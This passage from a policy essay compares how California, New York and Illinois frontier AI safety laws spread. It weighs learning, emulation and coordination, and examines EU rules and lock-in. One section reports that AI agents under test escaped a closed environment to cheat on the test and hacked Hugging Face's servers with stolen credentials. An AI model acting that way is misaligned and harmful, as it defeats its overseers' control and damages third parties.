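| Protecting reports on internal use | "All necessary precautions"; only staff with "a specific need to know" | "All reasonable precautions"; only staff "authorized to know" |
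| Yearly review of the law | From 2027, advice on three definitions | From 2028, advice on any part of the law |

New York made the incident clause stricter by shortening the deadline to 72 hours, and a developer can't gain time by waiting until it is certain that an incident occurred. The clause on precautions became slightly looser. Both laws include the finding about wildfires, which has no legal effect, and this is good evidence that New York's drafters started from California's text and changed what they cared about.

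An apparent drafting error in New York's law supports the same conclusion. California exempts companies' summaries of internal-use risks from public records requests, and the exemption cites the section that requires both the summaries and the frameworks. New York moved the summary requirement to its reporting section, but its exemption still cites the frameworks section, where the requirement would be if New York had kept California's arrangement.

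Hochul made her deal before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. No developer had yet filed anything under the law, so New York could hardly have learned from its results. She could still have learned that a large state had found wording its governor would sign and at least one major developer would support. Her complaint about specificity suggests that she thought California's text was clearer. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that she and legislative leaders used California's text as the framework for New York's.

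In her December announcement, she also spoke of a "unified benchmark" among the country's leading technology states. This is the best documentary evidence that matching California's law was itself a goal, and the changes to the bill are largely consistent with it. New York dropped the release ban, which would have given developers a separate rule to follow, and the spending threshold, which would have applied the law to different companies. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which a developer can meet while also complying with California's law. But the release ban was also the most burdensome clause in the bill, so a governor who only wanted a lighter law would have removed it too.

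Emulation is harder to assess, because a law copied out of respect for another state looks the same as one copied for convenience. Newsom did hope other states would imitate SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he presented it in his signing statement as a blueprint for them and spoke of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

### Requests for one standard, and threats from Washington

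Developers asked for a single standard while legislators considered these bills. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom urging California to harmonize its rules with others. It proposed that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have been a converter, letting one set of commitments satisfy two governments. Anthropic supported SB 53 but also wrote that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations".

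OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for: California's SB 53 recognizes equivalent federal rules for incident reporting. The law does not recognize European commitments in this way, and it has no such clause for the framework duty. New York copied the clause. SB 53 also directs California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to align them with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. The drafters evidently expected the state's rules to differ from federal ones for a while and made it easy to align them later.

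The letters show what the companies wanted, but they don't prove that the companies' requests changed the laws. Hochul's rewrite brought New York closer to the single standard the companies preferred and also cut their obligations, so a company could have lobbied for it for either reason. Illinois is a better test because legislators there added a duty that the companies had kept out of California's law.

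Meanwhile, Washington was pressing states not to regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, tied to federal broadband money, from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws it considered onerous. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and Illinois enacted its law the following July.

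Scholars usually cite coercion to explain why a government adopts a rule, but here the federal pressure was against adoption, and it failed to stop New York or Illinois. It may have worked elsewhere, but a study of enacted laws would miss any legislature that dropped its bill for fear of losing broadband money. The threats could also have encouraged states to copy California's wording, because each state that does so weakens the usual argument for federal preemption, which is that companies face a patchwork of state laws. Hochul's announcement, which contrasted a "unified benchmark" with federal inaction, fits this motive but doesn't show that she was trying to head off preemption.

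### Illinois and the return of the audit

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as "modeled in significant part" on California's and New York's, and the law seems to take different provisions from each. Its maximum penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, match New York's, not California's. Like California's law, it protects whistleblowers, but New York's final law does not include such protections, according to MultiState.

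Illinois's yearly independent audit has "no analog" in either state's law, according to Latham & Watkins, but earlier bills had proposed one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed audits from 2028, but the bill was vetoed. An early version of SB 53 included audits from 2030, which were later removed. Early drafts of the RAISE Act also included them. So did the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, a separate bill from the same session that combined frontier safety with rules on chatbots and child protection and would have applied the audits to large developers. Illinois therefore took text that had already passed elsewhere and added an audit clause that had repeatedly failed.

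Illinois legislators had only slightly more to learn from than Hochul did. They finished work on the bill in late May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, less than five months after SB 53 took effect. California's first official summary of safety incidents is not due until January 2027, and New York's first report comes a year after that. But some developers had already published frameworks under SB 53, and a legislator could have concluded from them that someone independent should check whether companies do what they write. Cooley similarly sees the audit as a step from relying on developers' own documents to verifying them. Legislators who reasoned this way would have been learning from SB 53's evident limits, since there was no record of its results.

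Prestige is at least as visible in the signing statement. Governor Pritzker said the law cemented Illinois as a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). A state that wants to lead can't simply copy, because California and New York already hold that position. It needs the familiar template, which makes its law look serious and workable, plus something nobody else has, so this kind of emulation changes the text as it spreads.

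Competition for business doesn't explain Illinois's audit requirement well. A state worried about driving away developers would not have added the most demanding duty in the country. The risk was small, though, because developers can't easily withhold a model from one large state and few have their headquarters in Illinois. The bill had broad bipartisan sponsorship.

Lawyers disagree about whether the audit breaks the pattern. Skadden considers the law part of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model taking shape. Both descriptions are accurate, because all three states impose the framework duty but only one adds the audit.

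Illinois also extended California's preemption of local AI rules, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists preemption among the features that Illinois added. SB 53 had already barred California's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserved the regulation of AI in general to the state. Each legislature was protecting its own rule from local variation, much as the federal government had complained of variation among the states.

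No other state has followed Illinois in requiring a yearly audit. In 2026 California passed laws on outside auditors, a subject it had dropped in 2025, but its developers still have no duty like the one in Illinois. The absence of followers is only weak evidence that the idea has failed to spread, because the first audits aren't due until 2028 and any state that copies the clause before then must do so without seeing its results.

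### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

The American states copied one another's wording, but the pattern abroad is looser. In their August 2026 mapping, Schwab and colleagues covered twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and counted the EU separately from France and Germany. They searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July for four kinds of rule on general-purpose AI: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a rule as absent only after a full search. Experts on every jurisdiction checked the results, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

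The search produced 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the individual provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya covered all four areas with instruments that apply across the economy, none of which were binding law. South Africa covered none because its government withdrew a draft policy in April 2026. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions' rules are converging in form but diverging in legal force.

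The definitions show the same mismatch. Only 42 of the 101 documents define general-purpose AI or something equivalent, and most of those 42 are not binding. Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 impose obligations without defining the class of models. In most jurisdictions with a definition, a developer trying to work out whether a rule applies must decide whether its model fits a written description. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability threshold and let an authority designate particular models.

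South Korea has the foreign rules most similar to the EU's. The country's 2025 Framework Act and the decree that followed require a broad class of AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risk, but they do not make model evaluation mandatory, whereas the EU does. Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have drafted bills that would impose mandatory duties on providers, but none had passed by the end of July.

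As some commentators have said, the EU AI Act has inspired few copies in binding law: almost no other jurisdiction has passed a statute that puts duties on the developers of the most capable models. The Act's vocabulary has spread much further. Guidance documents in many countries deal with systemic risk, model evaluation and serious incidents, and a reader who looked only at their headings might think that those countries had adopted the EU's rules.

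The mapping can't show that this vocabulary came from the EU. Schwab and colleagues recorded what each document requires, not where its drafters got the idea, and noted a link between two documents only where one names the other. Sixteen of the jurisdictions belong to a group of countries supporting the G7's Hiroshima Process, which addressed the most advanced AI systems in 2023, before the EU adopted its Act. The method also accounts for some of the agreement on form, because the researchers drew on the EU Act, the G7 process and work by the OECD to build their four categories, and then looked for documents that fitted. They acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's high coverage.

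To check for another possible distortion, the researchers removed twelve documents that qualified only because they define generative AI, and the pattern held. The sample isn't representative, though, because they chose it to cover a wide range of documents. It also leaves out voluntary company commitments, where the American template began.

Learning does not explain well why governments adopted the terms of frontier AI rules without binding duties. Governments that had learned that such duties work would enact them, but there was little experience to learn from. Emulation fits better, because using respected terms in a strategy document takes little effort. Competition could also explain the caution, if governments without a frontier developer feared that strict duties would delay the models their businesses want. Another possible reason is that legislatures often give new duties to existing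 regulators, which supervise the companies that use models and not the ones that build them. Four in five of the authorities in the mapping had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

Even inside the EU, the most detailed rules, those in the Code of Practice, have limited legal force. Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. Only a formal European standard creates that presumption, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU. A government that copied the Code would still have to decide whether to make it law.

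## What would make a shared frontier AI rule hard to leave

Most governments that have adopted the EU's vocabulary of systemic risk and model evaluation did so in non-binding documents, which they can easily drop. The laws of California, New York and Illinois bind developers and share most of their text. If any frontier AI rules are hard to leave because other governments have them too, these should be. Signs of such lock-in would include court rulings that all three states rely on, or audit firms built around the common template.

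### What a state would lose by differing

A state that rewrote its frontier law alone would lose the benefit of other states' rulings and guidance, but there is little of either yet. Only California's law has taken effect, and the Attorney General alone can sue for penalties under it, so judges have had little chance to interpret the template.

Much of what California learns will also stay there. The legislature exempted incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from public records requests, and the state's annual report on incidents will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. Officials may pass incident reports to the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but the law doesn't expressly mention regulators in other states. New York can read the frameworks developers publish under California's law, but it could do so even if its own law were completely different.

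Developers might also resist a departure that gave them extra work. The $500 million revenue threshold puts a rough limit on how much that work would matter to them. The table shows a case in which a departure forces each developer to employ 20 more people, at $500,000 a year each, to write a separate framework and separate reports, and a case with a deliberately high figure of 100 people.

| Developer's annual revenue | 20 extra staff ($10 million) | 100 extra staff ($50 million) |
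|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Anthropic keeps a voluntary safety policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, which suggests that the true cost of a second framework is low. If it were high, the company would presumably have made one document serve both purposes.

The limit applies only to paperwork. A state could impose much higher costs by requiring changes to the model itself, but developers would bear most of that expense even if all three states required the same changes. In the ten-jurisdiction example's terms, the bonus for matching looks too small to keep any jurisdiction from leaving.

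Sharing the rule makes it harder to loosen state by state, because if one state repealed it, developers would still need the frameworks the other two require. They therefore have little reason to lobby for repeal in a single state and would do better to ask Congress to override all three laws at once. Sharing the rule doesn't discourage a state from tightening it, as Illinois did by adding an audit.

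### Auditors, standards and trained staff

An audit industry that worked across several states would have a stake in the common template, but the industry hardly exists. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the Code's first draft, noted a scarcity of independent evaluators in November 2024. The shortage persisted in early 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that broad outside review of its risk reports wasn't feasible because no well-established organizations did such work. They reply that the company could help create them by committing to hire them. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, so few firms can depend on them yet.

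Technical standards could eventually make a shared rule harder for states to leave. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If every developer's framework relied on the same standard, a state that wanted different safeguards would have to argue against the whole profession. But after SB 53 passed, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, observed that the field still lacked agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, which left the states with little to share.

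Regulators' staff are also scarce. When the EU published its Code in July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Even a unit of that size would not be tied to the current rule, because someone who can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was sound would be just as useful under a law that had the government run the tests.

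These sources of lock-in will probably grow. By the early 2030s, there may be rulings on what it means for a developer to comply with its own framework, and audit firms may be checking frameworks in several states. A legislature that wants a different rule should therefore find it easier to adopt one in 2027 than in 2032.

### The duty to have a framework and what goes in it

Most of the thresholds and safeguards inside a framework are the developer's own choice, so changing what it contains is much easier than changing the duty to have one:

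| What would change | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's thresholds and safeguards in California | The developer | It publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days |
| A signatory's framework under the EU Code | The signatory | It records the change and its reasons in a changelog |
| SB 53's definitions or its framework duty | California's legislature | A new statute |
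| The text of the EU Code | The AI Office, with those it consults | A review at least every two years |
| The duties in the EU AI Act | The Commission, Parliament and Council | New EU legislation |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much the contents of a framework can change. First published in September 2023, it was the first framework of its kind from any AI company, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

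On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, "a comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026). According to Williams and Freund, the company dropped the pause commitment and removed nuclear and radiological risks from its categories. It also turned a security standard meant to stop even hostile governments from stealing model weights into an industry-wide recommendation. In return, it promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and it kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

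The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary and as a "living document". Its changelog lists nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026, and nobody had to amend SB 53 to allow these revisions. The contents of Anthropic's policy evidently change much faster than the duty to have a framework.

This case is limited evidence, though, because the policy Anthropic rewrote is not the document it relies on for SB 53. In a footnote to the July version, the company explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks. The rewrite therefore shows what developers do with a voluntary text. SB 53 itself gives them similar freedom with the framework it requires. A developer can make a "material modification" without official approval if it publishes the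 new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". Until it makes the change, the state can sue it for breaking the old framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quotes a blog post in which Anthropic said the law meant that commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly". That describes the clause well, since a developer may weaken a safeguard but has to do it in public.

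SB 53 does fix some of a framework's contents. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that escape control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the plan Anthropic published in December 2025 dealt with cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control. Two months later, Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer listed nuclear risks. Anthropic could drop a category from its own policy, but a framework written for California still has to address it.

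The EU Code leaves companies less freedom. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and to set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A signatory that abandoned a safeguard its competitors still used could have trouble meeting the state-of-the-art standard.

The contents of the frameworks also raise a coordination problem between companies. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy because, if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, less careful developers would set the pace. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will add more if others do, or if it has a clear lead. If its stated reason is sincere, the company would prefer stricter safeguards and is waiting for the others,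 much like a lax regulator in the stag hunt. A company that only wanted to save money could give the same reason, so the test is whether Anthropic adds safeguards when a competitor does so first. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but point out that a company that believes in it ought to push harder for regulation.

### Clauses that ease change

California's lawmakers expected some of their definitions to become outdated, and they required the Department of Technology to advise each year on "whether and how to update" them. The department must look for definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it. The yearly review does not include the framework duty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions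 by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. The Reason Foundation doubts that yearly advice will be enough to get the definitions updated.

SB 53's clause on equivalent federal rules is stronger but narrower. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rule. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates California's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops qualifying. The federal government could therefore create its own reporting system without making developers report twice. The clause does not cover another state's system, even a better one.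 Congress has a simpler way out, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The drafters of the EU Code treated it as temporary. The Commission endorsed it on 1 August 2025, and according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office will coordinate updates at least every two years. The first is therefore due by about August 2027, though new technology or experience with enforcement could bring it forward. The experts who led the drafting had asked for regular updates, partly so that companies could plan, and emergency updates only in rare cases.

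CSIS expected formal European standards to replace the Code eventually. The Code allows for this, since signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover its provisions. CSIS also expected the standards' writers to use the Code's risk tiers as a benchmark. If they do, choices made under a tight deadline in 2025 could survive in a text that is harder to revise, much as the early nuclear guidelines did.

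### The case for expecting lock-in

Shared definitions are the most plausible reason to expect lock-in between the states. The Reason Foundation warned that if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers would face a patchwork that is hard to comply with. It cited a Michigan bill that counts money spent instead of computing power. A state that heeded the warning might keep the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations even after it stopped making sense, which could happen soon. In the same article, the foundation says that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, in four years a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power, 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and the state laws would not cover it.

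However, different thresholds already coexist, and large developers have had to deal with both California's threshold and the EU's lower one since January 2026. If California alone lowered its threshold, the revenue test would limit most of the added work to companies that already write frameworks, and they could extend those documents to the extra models. In the EU, the concern is that the threshold will cover too many models. The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, a power that doesn't depend on what any American state does.

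Another argument is that a legal minimum becomes the most that companies will do. CSET sees the Code's safety chapter as such a minimum, and a company that meets it can cite its compliance when critics ask for more. SB 53 may even encourage developers to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking an ambitious framework but not for writing a modest one. Anthropic's new safety goals fit this concern, since the company says they are not hard commitments.

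The timing and Anthropic's stated motive fit less well with the idea that the legal floor has become a ceiling. Anthropic blamed competition for its weaker promises, and it still does things that SB 53 doesn't require, such as explaining publicly why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. In April 2026 it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, so its conduct can't settle whether the floor becomes a ceiling for other developers. Even if it does, that would explain why companies stop improving, but legislatures could still raise the floor. The Reason Foundation thinks they might if the reports become routine filings.

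Companies may also defend a system they have paid to build. They have hired compliance staff and published frameworks, and a new rule would waste some of that effort. Anthropic's statements suggest that the money matters less than the freedom the law leaves them. When it presented its compliance framework, Anthropic praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Yet when it endorsed the bill, it called the computing threshold an "acceptable starting point", wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and said that regulations "need to evolve as AI technology advances". A company with these views would probably accept new thresholds and more disclosure but resist a law that dictated its safeguards. It would resist such a law just as much if every state passed it on the same day, so a single state's rule could have the same kind of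 defenders as a shared one.

The hardest rule to remove may be the EU's. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an autumn 2025 essay from a blog critical of EU regulation, describes a "political lock-in". Only the Commission can propose EU laws, its officials build careers by passing them, and repealing a complex act means asking the people who negotiated its details to "admit error". Repeal would also need a majority in Parliament and the votes of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing 65% of the EU's population.

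The essay is now partly out of date. It reported that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, wanted the EU to suspend the Act's high-risk duties, but that officials in Brussels felt no urgency to do so. The EU postponed those duties the following year. The essay also acknowledges that the Commission can stop large parts of the Act from applying by changing what counts as high or systemic risk. Repeal remains difficult, and the 2026 amendments left the duties for frontier developers in place. But the obstacles the essay describes are all inside the EU's institutions, and they would be the same if no other country had regulated AI.

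Within the EU, though, sharing the rule does make it harder to leave. A member state that disliked the Act's duties for frontier models could not repeal them at home the way a US state can repeal its own law. It would have to persuade the Commission and most of the other governments to change the rule for everyone.

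## Evidence that would tell the mechanisms apart

When several governments pass similar laws one after another, almost every mechanism can explain the sequence. The later governments may have learned from the first, admired it, or wanted to avoid differing from it. They may also have ignored it and reacted to the same event, as when two coastal states tighten their building codes after a hurricane.

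The statistician Francis Galton raised a related difficulty in 1889, in response to a paper that compared marriage laws across many peoples. As Gilardi recounts in his 2012 survey of diffusion research, Galton asked how independent the customs were, since some peoples might have taken theirs from a common source, making those customs "duplicate copies of the same original". Researchers still use the name "Galton's problem" for the risk of mistaking copies for independent cases. Anyone studying how laws spread also has to avoid the opposite mistake of treating independent reactions to one event as copying.

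Shared wording in frontier AI laws can leave its source unclear. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both state their computing threshold in words from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The phrase alone doesn't show whether New York copied it from California or both states copied it from the order.

### What the usual methods can separate

An event-history model, the method behind the study of smoking laws in American cities, uses one row of data per state per year until the state adopts the law. Giving each year its own baseline odds of adoption controls for anything that affects every state equally, such as a national scandal, but not for a shock that affects some states more than others. If an AI accident alarms Democratic governors more than Republican ones, Democratic states will act at the same time and appear to be copying one another.

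A dataset covering all fifty states in 2025 and 2026 would have just under 100 state-year observations, only three of them adoptions of a frontier AI law. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about ten adoptions per factor, so three are too few to estimate the effect of even one factor. All three states also have large populations and Democratic governors, and no statistical method could separate the effects of those two features.

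Other studies use pairs of governments, as the research on abandoned welfare policies did. Each row pairs a possible borrower with a possible source, and the researcher checks whether the borrower became more like the source. This design is suited to studying learning, because it can show whether governments follow successful sources and ignore failed ones. Fifty states make 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because New York's single decision appears in 49 of them as the borrower's. An earlier frontier law could have influenced a later one in only three pairs: California and New York, California and Illinois, and New York and Illinois. Pairs can also suggest influence where there is none. If every state becomes stricter at once, each seems to be moving toward the states that were already strict.

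Even with enough cases, the measurements are often ambiguous. In a 2016 article, Gilardi reports a review of more than 100 diffusion studies that counted 121 uses of six common indicators. Researchers used geographic closeness as an indicator of learning ten times, emulation eleven times and competition three times. Finding that states follow their neighbours is therefore little help in identifying which mechanism is at work. Policy success was a better indicator, since 18 of its 21 uses were for learning and none for competition.

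One remedy is a placebo test, which looks for influence where the proposed mechanism predicts none. Lloyd, Simmons and Stewart argued that countries copy their neighbours' laws against human trafficking because a crackdown in one country diverts traffickers into the next. Countries linked by many roads did tend to follow one another. Road links had no effect on laws that protect victims or punish trafficking inside a country, where diversion isn't an issue. For AI, a researcher could compare frontier laws with rules on how state agencies use AI themselves. Developers gain nothing when those rules match across states. If New York followed California just as closely on them, a wish to spare developers from differing state rules would be a poor explanation for its frontier law.

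Text-reuse analysis needs the fewest cases. It searches documents for long runs of shared words, and dates or leftover errors often show who copied whom. Gilardi cites Venezuela's blacklist of tax havens, which the government copied from Mexico's so literally that the law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Because Mexico's list had included Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself. The finding about wildfires in New York's law is similar evidence.

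Comparing the wording of laws, though, misses ideas that legislators borrow and put in their own words. It also can't reveal motives, as New York's law showed, so researchers have to read letters and debates or interview the people involved. Debates can be especially useful for identifying emulation, because they show whether the burden of proof has shifted to a policy's opponents.

There are many more bills than laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted more than 600 AI bills in 47 states in 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. Most are unrelated to frontier models, but a study of bills would include those that failed, which a count of three statutes leaves out.

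### What each mechanism should produce

The mechanisms lead to different expectations about what happens after a rule has spread:

| Mechanism | Who should move first | What a lone departure should lead to | How rules respond to new evidence | What ends the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A group acting together, or one jurisdiction large enough to bring the rest along | Losses for the state that left, until it returns or enough others follow | Little change until governments expect others to move, then many changes at once | A joint switch to another rule |
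| Network effects | A state that makes little use of others' rulings and guidance | Lost guidance for the state and a second compliance system for firms | Small revisions to the common text, rarely a new one | A new text with enough users, or a converter |
| Sunk costs | A state that has spent little on the old rule | The same expense for the state as in a joint switch | Slow change, and slower as the rule ages | Old systems need replacing anyway |
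| Trading up | A large market with a strict rule | If stricter, firms comply elsewhere too and support copies of it | Change starts in the large market and spreads through firms | The large market repeals its rule, or separate versions become cheap |
| Learning | A state with relevant experience or a well-staffed legislature | Others watch the results and follow if they are good | Rules change in the direction of the evidence, including repeal | Evidence that the rule fails |
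| Emulation | A government that others admire | Imitation if the state is admired, otherwise little reaction | Change only after admired governments change | The model loses its prestige |
| Coercion | Whichever government the stronger one presses hardest | Penalties from the stronger government | Change only if the stronger government's demands change | The pressure stops |

The order in which states adopt a rule is the least useful evidence. California is a large market with a professional legislature, and other states admire it, so its going first fits at least three of the mechanisms. A lone departure is more informative because under some mechanisms a state would leave only if others did too. Coordination and network effects will often look alike, since network effects are one source of the gain from matching other states' rules. Court rulings and guidance help to distinguish them. Pure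 coordination could operate even if no court had ever ruled, so if a state leaves and its courts struggle without other states' decisions, that is a network effect.

### One update by Bayes' rule

Suppose a state drops the shared rule, adopts a different one alone, and two years later has neither lost anything noticeable nor gone back. Bayes' rule shows how far this should change our beliefs. Take coordination, trading up, learning and emulation as the only candidates, with a prior probability of 0.25 each. The likelihoods, meaning the probability of seeing such an unpunished departure if each mechanism were the true one, are invented for illustration:

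- Coordination: 0.1, because a state that leaves alone should suffer for it.
- Trading up: 0.4, because a large state can set a stricter rule and firms will adjust.
- Learning: 0.4, because a state with its own evidence has no reason to wait for others.
- Emulation: 0.2, because few states would abandon a respected model, though one that did might lose nothing.

For coordination, the updated probability is

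(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.025 / 0.275 ≈ 0.09.

The same calculation gives about 36% for trading up, 36% for learning and 18% for emulation. One departure lowers the probability of coordination from 25% to 9% but can't separate trading up from learning, because it was equally likely under both. To separate those two, we would need to see when others follow. Trading up becomes more likely if developers extend the new rule to other states before anyone knows whether it works, while learning becomes more likely if other legislatures wait for results before following.

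The answer depends on what counts as a departure. Illinois's audit leaves the shared framework duty intact, so Illinois keeps almost all the benefits of matching. Even under coordination, nobody would punish such an addition, so a likelihood of 0.4 would be more reasonable than 0.1. The probability of coordination would then rise slightly, to 0.4 / 1.4 ≈ 0.29. A fair test would be a rule that replaces the framework duty or makes developers do the same thing in two incompatible ways. The calculation also assumes a single mechanism, but a state could easily copy a law out of respect and keep it because its staff have learned it.

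### Legislators' response to the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat on the test and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Other major developers disclosed losses of control too.

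These incidents are a useful test because every legislature heard about them at roughly the same time and they exposed a possible gap in the shared template. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, so a hack that hurt nobody may not have to be reported under that provision. If the benefits of matching were holding the rules in place, we would expect modest amendments that all three states could share. Otherwise, legislators should have been willing to go further even if other states did not.

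Up to early December 2026, legislators and governors proposed both kinds of change, and some of their proposals stay within the template. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered officials and outside experts to recommend changes to California law by 16 November. They were to consider independent checks on developers' frameworks and a wider range of reportable incidents, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」* reports that a bill from New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes would require a yearly review by an independent third party, much like Illinois' audit. The new version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would also expand incident reporting.

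Others go well beyond it. Newsom's panel also had to study a mandatory "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model, and whether to station independent monitors inside AI companies. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revives parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. A second bill from Gounardes would let New York set minimum standards for frameworks, whose contents developers now mostly decide for themselves. A Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models every four months. Anthropic backed it, while OpenAI supported a narrower version.

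Most new proposals in Congress were of this second kind:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance. It borrows the states' $500 million revenue threshold and California's 15-day reporting deadline, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, but it measures computing power in dollars.
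- Six House members proposed security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit, as Henrys, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, reports.
- A September bill would create security standards for AI agents (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
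- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The shared template evidently didn't stop politicians in the states that have it from proposing more rules. That is mild evidence against coordination and network effects, and it would be stronger if legislatures had passed these proposals. California signed two laws on AI auditors in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, but legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the incidents can explain at most their final passage. Most of the proposals also add duties on top of the framework, so a developer subject to a kill-switch requirement would still write the same document for all three states. The proposals therefore hardly test how hard it would be to leave the template.

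Galton's problem makes influence between the states hard to judge. Three days after Newsom's order, Governor Hochul said New York would look into kill switches. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, describes this as following California's lead and as a reversal for a governor who had cut her own law back toward California's a year earlier. Emulation would explain the move, since California had no results to learn from. But both governors were also reacting to the same alarm about AI, and both could have taken the idea from the House bill of July, so the three-day gap alone doesn't show that California influenced New York.

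A joint statement on 4 September is more suggestive. The sponsors of the three state laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked AI companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development and to let third parties verify it. They added that this was no substitute for legislation. The three are well placed to solve any coordination problem between their states, because they could introduce the same amendment in each. If they do so in 2027 and make each amendment conditional on the others passing, they care about having matching laws. If the states enact different responses and keep them, that would count against coordination and network effects. If no state changes its law by the end of 2027, inertia or satisfaction with the present laws would be a better explanation than any of the seven mechanisms.

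### Tests from 2027 onward

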